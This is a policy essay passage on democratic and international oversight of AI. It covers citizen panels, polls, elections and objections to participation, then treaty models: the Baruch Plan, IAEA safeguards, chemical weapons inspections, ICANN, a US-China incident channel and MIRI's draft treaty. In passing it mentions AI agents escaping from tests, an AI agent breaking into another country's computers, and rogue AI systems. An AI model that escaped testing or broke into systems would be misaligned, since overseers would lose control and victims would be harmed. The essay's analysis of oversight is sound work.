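In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to about 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to an online assembly. It chose about 450 of the volunteers to reflect the population. They met by video for a day in groups of about ten, using Stanford University software that managed the discussion, and questioned experts between sessions. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, recalls that one group wanted any platform that ran an unverified advertisement to compensate the victims.

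In July 2024, Taiwan's parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Large platforms must verify who is paying for an advertisement and tell users who it is, quickly remove fraudulent advertisements once officials notify them, and disclose the use of deepfakes. A platform that fails to remove a scam may have to share liability for the victims' losses.

The assembly was a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. It had no legal power, so it was at L1, the same level as Collective Constitutional AI. But it was part of a much more consequential process, because a parliament was ready to legislate and the question was concrete. The assembly probably wasn't the only cause of the law, since fraud was already a serious political problem and officials were working on it. More likely, it showed legislators how far the public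 would let them go.

The verification rule also addresses the fear that fighting AI abuse requires monitoring everyone. It applies to advertisers, while ordinary users can still post without proving who they are. A public worried about both fraud and censorship accepted a narrow control on advertisers, who were the easiest to check.

Even random invitations don't produce a perfect sample. About 1 in 440 of the people who got a text took part, and people who agree to spend a day discussing internet fraud are likely to be more interested in politics than those who don't. Organisers can balance the panel by age or region, but not easily by how much people trust the government.

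Self-selection is a bigger problem when anyone can take part. Seger and colleagues think volunteers have only a weak claim to speak for the public. In Taiwan's conversation on AI regulation, the 44 participants in the discussion workshop that followed the online vote were all self-selected. Britain's 2014 consultation on embryo research had the same weakness. The largest conversation in Gelauff's data had more than 33,000 participants, but they were supporters of Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement. They were the right people to ask about the movement's programme, but even a group that large wouldn't be representative of Germany.

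### A national panel that came too late

Belgium held a national mini-public on AI in early 2024, when it chaired the Council of the European Union. Sixty people chosen by lot met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote down what they wanted from European AI policy.

The panel was well designed for discussion but badly timed. Negotiators had agreed the main rules of the AI Act in December 2023, and the European Parliament approved the text the following March, before the panel had finished. Its members could comment on how governments should carry out the law, but they had no realistic chance of changing what it prohibited. Organisers who want a panel to influence a decision have to find out when it will be made and schedule the panel to finish before then.

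A panel of 60 is also too small to measure public opinion precisely. If the population were evenly split on a question, the vote of a purely random panel of 60 could easily be 12 or 13 percentage points away from 50%, compared with about 3 points for a survey of 1,000. The panel's value lies in the reasons its members give after hearing the evidence, and those reasons need to be published with the votes.

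Other governments rely on organised groups instead of panels chosen by lot. Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI* says that the Dominican Republic is writing an AI code of ethics with civil society organisations and technologists, and that a dialogue in Colombia is producing a draft law. In this approach, called multi-stakeholder governance, governments share rule-making with companies, experts and civil society. The groups usually know the subject better than randomly chosen citizens, but nobody elected them, and the best-funded can afford to attend every meeting. The article supports such projects but gives no evidence of their results.

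### Polls and elections

Polls reach far more people than panels do, and they suggest that most Americans want AI regulated. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Most Democrats and most Republicans chose the rules. The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 5,000 adults in August 2024 and found that 58% worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far. AI experts gave almost the same answers.

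These figures make it hard to claim that strong oversight could only be imposed on an unwilling public, but they don't show which kind of oversight people want. Someone who tells a pollster that safety is worth a delay may not have considered whether inspectors should read stored conversations, or whether a rival country would slow down too. Legislators can get a general direction from a poll, and a panel can then work through the tradeoffs.

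Elections, unlike polls and panels, let the public remove the people in charge. AI companies clearly thought the November 2026 midterms mattered. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose what it considered excessive regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate.

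But the Democrats' victory doesn't show what voters think about AI, because each voter's single choice for each office also had to reflect their views on prices, immigration, the president and everything else. Narrower contests are better evidence. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had opposed, won his primary easily, though even his win may owe more to local politics than to the bill. Several cities also voted on licence-plate cameras as a separate question.

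### Does AI need its own democratic bodies?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks many calls for participation are misguided. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

1. Many of these decisions don't need special democratic approval, because they don't exercise the kind of power over people that has to be legitimised.
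2. Legislatures, courts and agencies already govern much of what AI does.
3. Participation takes time and money, and people with little of either will take part less.
4. The public can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
5. Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that make people ask for it.

Himmelreich would improve the democratic quality of the agencies and officials who already make decisions, so he isn't against democratic control. His proposal is close to what Bovens's test of accountability requires.

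Ovadya and colleagues partly answer his first objection. They think the case for public decisions is strongest when a decision harms outsiders who can't easily avoid the harm, and when that harm is large enough to justify the effort of involving the public. By this standard, a company can choose its app's colour on its own, but the public has a stronger claim to help decide whether it releases a model that could help someone attack hospitals, because patients can't opt out.

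His second objection is strong where regulators already have legal power over AI. The European Commission, for example, can already restrict a dangerous model, so giving a separate citizens' body the same power would make it unclear who was responsible. The objection is weaker where governments have left decisions to companies. Ovadya and colleagues add that companies often decide before governments can regulate, and that their models affect people in countries whose legislatures have no power over those companies.

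The third objection sets a practical limit. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify many points where collective choices could shape an AI system, including whether to build it at all, the data, the labels, the design and the training goals. Suppose regulators held a panel the size of the Belgian one, with 60 people serving six days each, at each of these five points for 20 new models a year. The 100 panels would take up 36,000 person-days a year, mostly on questions that few participants cared about. Bachmann and colleagues accept that advocacy groups or regulators with technical knowledge could represent the public at some of these points. Holding a few panels on questions that affect many models at once would be more sensible.

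### When the majority wants repression

Public participation doesn't guarantee freedom. A frightened majority might want every chatbot conversation checked for signs of terrorism. If a citizens' panel recommended these checks, they would gain support but be just as intrusive.

This worry is realistic. One statement submitted to the Collective Constitutional AI project was "The AI should report illegal activity". The organisers removed it because the model couldn't report anything, so nobody found out how many participants would have supported it. Companies now run AI agents that can send messages on their own, so the proposal would be practical today.

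*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would apply to everyone. The Polis score is meant to prevent this, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. In the worked example, suppose 285 of the 300 people in the large group and 95 of the 100 in the small one supported a proposal to monitor members of a small religion. The 20 opponents include every member of that religion, but they are spread across both groups because they disagree with each other about everything else. The proposal would score about 0.89, more than twice as high as statement B.

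Blair and colleagues propose scores that don't depend on a single division into groups. One such score takes each of the other statements in turn, compares the people who approved it with those who didn't, and averages the results. This would pick up some divisions that Polis misses. But a minority is still only a small part of the total, and no scoring formula can replace a right that a majority can't vote away.

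Mini-publics have a similar weakness. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a purely random panel of 60 has about a 30% chance of including none of its members. Organisers can reserve places for the group or invite people from it to give evidence, but only if they think of the group beforehand.

The safest solution is to limit what a panel may decide. Its instructions could let it choose how long a company should keep safety records, for example, but not whether police may read a political opponent's messages without a warrant. Courts would enforce that limit, as they would against a legislature. Some people dislike giving unelected judges power over a democratic body, but without that power a majority could use AI oversight to silence the people who wanted to change it.

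### Questions for the public and questions for experts

As a rough rule, the public should decide what risks and intrusions are acceptable, while experts estimate how large they are. Suppose specialists think a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster. A public panel can judge whether the model's medical benefits are worth that risk, but it can't tell whether the true figure is 1 in 100 and shouldn't settle that question by a vote.

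The two jobs overlap more than this suggests, because experts make value judgements too. A specialist who counts only deaths will give a different estimate from one who also counts lost freedoms. Panels should therefore be able to ask what an estimate leaves out and to call experts the sponsor didn't choose.

| Question | What the public can contribute | What experts have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Should AI be used for this purpose at all? | A recommendation, followed by a vote in the legislature | Explain the likely effects and the alternatives |
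| How much privacy should people give up for safety? | The limits of acceptable monitoring | Find the least intrusive method that works |
| What should trigger an emergency order? | Which harms are serious enough | Define signs of those harms that officials can detect |
| How should a chatbot handle a political dispute? | General principles, or a choice between several chatbots | Test whether the model follows them |
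| Which design should a model have? | Preferences about cost, fairness or energy use | Choose the design |
| Can this model help someone make a pathogen? | Very little | Run the tests in secret and report to the regulator |
| Should officials shut down an agent tonight? | Nothing on the night, but a role in the later review | Advise the agency, which has to decide at once |

The public seems to accept some of this division. In the Gallup survey, about seven in ten people wanted independent experts to test AI systems, far more than wanted the companies to do it.

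A public panel can't study sensitive material, such as the details of a pathogen test, because 60 strangers can't be expected to keep it secret. But its members can discuss types of harm in advance without seeing any dangerous instructions. For example, they can consider how many deaths a model would have to make possible before officials could block it.

L2 is probably the best level for emergency triggers. The panel would write a list of harms, which would take effect after a fixed period unless the legislature rejected or changed it in a recorded vote and published its reasons. This would prevent officials from quietly ignoring the list and give technical advisers time to identify any harm that nobody could measure. The legislature could call a new panel every two or three years, since a list written in 2024 might not have included agents that escape from tests.

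Going further, to L3 or above, would create a new problem because voters can't remove a panel chosen by lot, and its members go home when they have finished. If the panel made a binding decision about AI that no elected body could reverse, the public would have to live under a rule made by people it couldn't question or replace. A panel might still make binding decisions on small matters for a limited time, and Ovadya and colleagues mention a possible two-year rule. But representatives whom the public can vote out should keep the final vote on powers as serious as halting a model or inspecting private data.

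## International control without a world government

Voters can remove only their own representatives, and a company that can't train a dangerous model in one country may be able to train it in another. Limits on AI would therefore have to bind every country with enough chips to break them. Peter Thiel fears that this would take a world state that nothing could check. But a state does several jobs at once, and countries that sign a treaty can give those jobs to different bodies or keep some for themselves. Four of them matter here:

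- agreeing the rules;
- verifying that members obey them;
- settling disputes about what happened or what the rules mean;
- punishing members that break the rules.

The table shows who does each job in four schemes. The first never took effect, and the last is MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence.

| Scheme | Rules | Verification | Disputes | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Treaty | An authority that owns the world's uranium | The authority, then the UN Security Council | Security Council, with no veto |
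| Nuclear safeguards | Treaty | International inspectors | A 35-member board, by majority vote | Security Council, with vetoes, or individual governments |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Treaty | International inspectors | A 41-member council and a conference of all members | Members, or the Security Council with vetoes |
| MIRI draft | Treaty, which the United States and China can amend | A technical body and national intelligence agencies | The United States and China, by consensus | Any member, with a later review by the United States and China |

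### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. An American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. As Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, this body would have owned the world's uranium and thorium mines, overseen nuclear research and production, and licensed peaceful uses. The committee preferred ownership because it doubted that inspectors could police national programmes, according to a history by Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant.

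President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building its own bomb, proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. Under either plan, one side would have had to trust the other in the meantime.

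The UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The plan went no further because the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council.

The veto clause was only one reason the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, judge that the failure was "overdetermined", since the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had for the plan. Oppenheimer later called it "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". We therefore cannot tell whether a milder version would have succeeded.

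Owning the mines wouldn't have worked for long, because by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more common than the committee thought. An AI treaty that relied on today's few chip factories would run a similar risk.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that most AI researchers who study the plan treat its failure as a warning, though some want to revive the idea of an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe point out one difference that makes AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, extra bombs add little to its security. But there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful, so rivals would always have a reason to keep developing it.

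### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest role than Baruch's authority. Countries keep their own nuclear material, and the agency checks that they don't divert it to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the system works like this for a country without nuclear weapons:

1. The country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it.
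2. Each site keeps accounts. If a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should end with 105 kg.
3. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them and take samples. If they find only 104 kg, they have to decide whether measurement errors could explain the gap.
4. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material.
5. If the country can't explain a discrepancy or refuses access, the agency's board can find it in breach and report it to the Security Council.

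No country can veto the board's finding, but any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a punishment. An AI agency could use similar accounts to check whether a company's declared training runs matched the amount of work its chips had done.

Nuclear inspections have a mixed record. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and inspectors then used its production records to check that it had declared all its enriched uranium. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while trying to enrich uranium at sites it hadn't declared. After that failure, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up a protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access to undeclared sites, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

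In 1992 inspectors analyzed samples and found that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The government refused a special inspection, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Verification worked, but UN sanctions didn't make North Korea stop, and a world government might have done no better unless it was willing to fight a war.

Punishment can also damage verification. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify where the country's highly enriched uranium was.

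The IAEA also has an easier job than an agency that had to restrain the strongest countries, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union restrained each other without any central authority under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Each side inspected the other's bases, and together they destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating the treaty.

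### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, about 72,000 tonnes in total.

Chemical companies and armies both have secrets that are unrelated to chemical weapons, so the negotiators devised a procedure called managed access. During an inspection of a suspected site, the host country may:

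- remove sensitive papers and cover sensitive equipment;
- log off computers;
- let inspectors choose only some of the buildings at random;
- limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present.

In return, the country has to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns another way. These methods would suit a data centre, where inspectors could pick machines at random and check what kind of work they were doing without seeing a company's code or its customers' messages.

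Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it, so the accused country can't block it alone. The United States, Russia and China all accepted this rule. Great powers may therefore accept inspections they can't veto, even if they would reject punishments on the same terms.

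But no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The host can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. A chemical plant is hard to clean up in that time, but a developer could copy a secret model elsewhere and delete the original within hours.

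Some members have cheated. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had used sarin and chlorine. Russia said in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole stockpile. The next year, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

When investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack in 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of their UN mandate. In 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks. Such investigations no longer needed Security Council approval, although Russia could still veto UN sanctions.

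### Internet names

Governments don't have to run every international body. For example, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit that uses multi-stakeholder governance, coordinates the directory that makes a web address lead to the same place everywhere.

Until 2016, ICANN ran the central part of the internet's address directory under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. When the government planned to let the contract expire, Senator Ted Cruz warned that the change would help Russia, China and Iran censor the internet. Four American states sued to stop it, but a judge refused to block the change, and the contract ended on 1 October.

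Five groups can now hold ICANN's board to account. They represent the organisations behind generic domains such as .com, the managers of country domains such as .fr, the regional bodies that allocate internet addresses, individual users, and governments. They can reject a budget or remove a director. If four of the five agree, they can remove the whole board except the chief executive. They can enforce these powers in Californian courts. The board therefore answers to a forum that can impose consequences, as Mark Bovens's definition of accountability requires, although most internet users have never heard of that forum.

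Cruz's fear has not come true so far. Authoritarian governments censor a great deal, but they do it through networks and companies in their own countries, which they could already control before 2016.

ICANN's success is weak evidence that rivals could restrain each other's AI, because almost everyone gains from using the same directory of internet addresses. A country that broke away would mainly make its own websites harder to reach, so the rules need little enforcement. When Ukraine asked ICANN in 2022 to cut off Russia's .ru domain, ICANN refused and said its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone.

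Under an arms treaty, by contrast, a country gains most by cheating while its rivals obey. In a hypothetical example, a government gains 10 units if it breaks a treaty undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. On average, the government then benefits from cheating only if the chance of detection is below 25%. If it thought a secret AI project could bring lasting dominance worth 1,000 units, the same penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection was above 97%.

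Beliefs about AI matter as much as inspections, because a government would have little reason to cheat on an international agreement if it agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would probably kill its own citizens too.

### What governments have agreed about AI

The UN General Assembly has appointed an independent scientific panel of 40 experts on AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel warned that by the time scientists fully understand advanced AI, it may be too late for effective safeguards.

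A few days later, governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

The UN's scientific panel on AI can't inspect anyone or issue rules. It might still help negotiators, because countries are unlikely to agree on a limit if they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that the panel's advice is political as well as scientific. The panel worries that a few companies hold too much power but also wants AI to spread quickly, which would require more investment from those same companies.

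After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and its next round was due by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

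In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that work on the AI dialogue with China had begun. He expected the two countries to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Sputnik didn't report any agreed procedure.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, because a government can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, was slow to report the Medicare break-in.

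Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than these limited results. The two sides can use the channel without trusting each other very much, which is an advantage over a more ambitious scheme. But it sets no limits on AI and gives nobody the power to check what either side is building.

### Two countries in charge

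MIRI's draft treaty would do much more. It has a written decision procedure, whereas *AI 2040* leaves the presidents to improvise when they disagree. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. The council would appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss them early. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

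This isn't a world government, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have a superior. For other countries it comes closer to one:

- Amendments: the council could change the treaty for everyone by consensus. Other members could suggest changes, but the council wouldn't have to adopt them.
- Inspections: a challenge inspection would need the consent of the whole council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself.
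- Disputes: an accused country would have five days to explain itself. If the dispute continued, the council would rule on it, even if the accused was one of the council's own members.
- Punishment: any member could sabotage or bomb a project that it had credible evidence was building superintelligence, even in a country that had never signed. It would have to publish its reasons, and the council would review the attack afterwards.
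- Withdrawal: a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack it if it resumed dangerous work.

Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and can find against a country without its consent. They also model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its most important rule, which is that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

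The withdrawal rule would be especially hard on a democracy. Suppose voters in Canada elected a government that had promised to leave the treaty. To leave, Canada would have to give up its most powerful computers, and it would still face the threat of attack. Scher and colleagues have a reason for making withdrawal difficult, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built a bomb. But the difficulty also limits what voters can change through a national election.

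Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan. They consider the present course far riskier, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That risk is a good reason to prefer some treaty to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't justify the plan's decision rules. Amendments could bind only the countries that accepted them, and arbitrators from other countries could hear disputes. The council could adopt the convention's rule on inspections, which both great powers have accepted before. Taking away their veto over punishment would be much harder, since the attempt to do so was part of why the Baruch Plan failed.

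### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) proposes a network of laboratories in several countries to research safe AI and defences against "rogue" AI systems that pursue harmful goals. The laboratories would be accountable to the public, unlike the private companies that now lead the field.

A network of laboratories has an advantage over a single international laboratory. If one host country became a dictatorship and seized its laboratory, the other laboratories would still have comparable AI and people who understood it. But a network would also give thieves several places to steal from, and the laboratories would have to decide which dangerous results to share.

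The network would complement a treaty but couldn't replace one, because it wouldn't by itself stop a company or government outside it from building something dangerous. It would also need a specific form of public accountability. Each laboratory could report to its own parliament, for example, and auditors from the other countries could check that it wasn't doing secret work for its army. A laboratory in China could accept the foreign auditors, but it would have no freely elected parliament to report to. If the network excluded China for that reason, the Chinese government would probably see it as a project of its rivals.

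### Treaties with authoritarian governments

Any treaty that limited the leading AI developers would have to include China, whose citizens can't vote out their rulers. Such a treaty could protect those rulers, because other governments might say less about repression to keep the deal alive. Critics of the 2013 chemical weapons agreement with Syria made this complaint. That agreement relied on President Assad's government to hand over its chemicals, which gave outside powers a reason to deal with him while he was still fighting his opponents.

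A treaty could also weaken accountability inside democracies. Scher and colleagues suggest that the inspectors they propose might adapt a rule that intelligence agencies use, under which nobody may pass on shared information without the permission of the agency that supplied it. They note that the rule could restrict sharing even with oversight bodies. If China supplied the evidence against an American company, it might be able to stop Congress from seeing that evidence.

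Defenders of treaties reply that each democracy can protect its own public. It can require a vote in its legislature before joining, publish the treaty's text, and let its courts review how officials carry out the treaty. The United States did all this with the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. One requires officials to get a warrant from a judge before a challenge inspection if the owner of the site doesn't consent. International inspectors can therefore work in the United States without overriding the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

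Domestic safeguards can weaken a treaty. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other governments can claim the same exception, and a country with something to hide would be the most likely to use it. For AI, a warrant requirement would be a better safeguard than a presidential exemption, since a judge would have to give reasons and the president could not protect a favoured company.

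Ratification has other limits. American presidents make most international agreements without a Senate vote, and President Trump withdrew from the 1987 missile treaty without one. Legislators usually have to accept or reject a finished text, and under the MIRI draft the council could change that text after they had approved it. To limit this, a legislature could approve the treaty for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and require its own vote on any amendment. Other member countries might reasonably object that this would make the treaty less reliable, but a treaty that voters had come to hate would not be very reliable either.

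The reply is therefore fairly good for people who live in democracies, provided that their legislatures insist on these terms before joining, but it does nothing for people in China. The AI systems that a treaty left in a government's hands could be very useful for watching its own citizens. Arms control didn't save the Soviet Union's rulers, who signed a major nuclear weapons treaty in July 1991 and lost power that December, but nuclear missiles are little use for domestic surveillance.

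Negotiators could at least avoid making this worse. Inspectors who check chips and training runs don't need the names of chatbot users, so the treaty could forbid governments from sharing them. The MIRI draft would also offer asylum and safe passage to people who report violations, and to their families. A Chinese engineer who wanted to report a secret project would still have to contact a foreign government without the police finding out.
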